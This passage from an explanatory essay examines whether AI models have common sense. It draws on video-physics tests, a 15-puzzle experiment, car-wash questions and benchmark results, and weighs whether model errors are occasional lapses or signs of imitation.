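Physical common sense can also be tested by having a system generate video, rather than answer written questions like those about falling glasses and car washes. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues gave several video generators the opening of filmed experiments and compared the continuations with what had happened. They found that the models' understanding of physics was severely limited, and that models with more realistic-looking videos were not more accurate. These results support Marcus and Davis's doubts about Sora, but the generators in the study are now nearly two years old.

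Robots provide the hardest test of common sense, because a wrong prediction can make them drop things. But a robot can also fail for other reasons. It may drop a cup because it doesn't know that cups break, because it misjudged where the handle was, or because its hand slipped. A useful trial would record the cause of each failure and include some unexpected situations, such as a cat on the worktop.

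### Two ways to read the mistakes

People interpret the same results differently. Some think the best models have broad common sense with irregular lapses, like a clever but distracted person. Others think the models imitate what people write about everyday situations without understanding it, and make mistakes when imitation isn't enough.

A small experiment supports the second reading. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model learned only to predict the next move in a written solution. It then solved 99.9% of random boards it had never seen. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move.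 It did the same with a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had almost certainly never seen an easy board. A person learns the easy boards first and works up to the hard ones, but this model did well only on the kinds of boards that were common in its training. Bhatia's experiment shows that a system can be extremely good at hard problems and still lack something that every beginner has. The leading models may not be like this, since they have learned from a vast range of text and have had further training on solving problems.

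The two readings lead to different predictions. If the models have common sense with lapses, a model that gets a question wrong should often get it right on another try, or after someone points out the relevant fact. Its error rate on new questions should also fall as models improve. If the models only imitate common sense, they should make the same mistakes every time, mostly in unusual situations that look like common ones. Correcting a model's answer to a famous example should do little to improve its answers to similar questions.

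The leading models' results mostly fit the first set of predictions. The best five models in Google DeepMind's exam solved every variant within four tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected its answer to the car wash question after one hint. Scores on SimpleBench's private questions rose nearly fivefold in two years, which would be hard to achieve by imitation because the answers were unpublished. On Li and colleagues' paired questions, a model that ignored the constraint would show no difference between its two columns, but even Llama 4 Scout's differed by 41 points.

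But imitation does explain where many of the lapses occur. People very often write that short trips are better on foot, and hardly ever that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Many stories have cats chasing mice. The smaller models favored the usual answer so strongly that distance affected their answers about the car wash in almost the same way as their answers about a trip for coffee. The larger models seem to overcome this tendency most of the time but still have it, so their errors are less random than a distracted person's.

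Li and colleagues' pairs would be a good way to measure how far this has gone, because a model cannot do well on both halves of a pair by always giving the cautious answer. They tested ten models as of July, none from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families. A new set of errands that require bringing something, such as a dog to the vet or a bicycle to the repair shop, would show whether the newest models have learned the general point or only the case of the car.

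A model that got such errands right would still be some way from being a dependable colleague. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general ability. Office work takes specialist skill as well as common sense, so the result doesn't show which of the two the models lacked.
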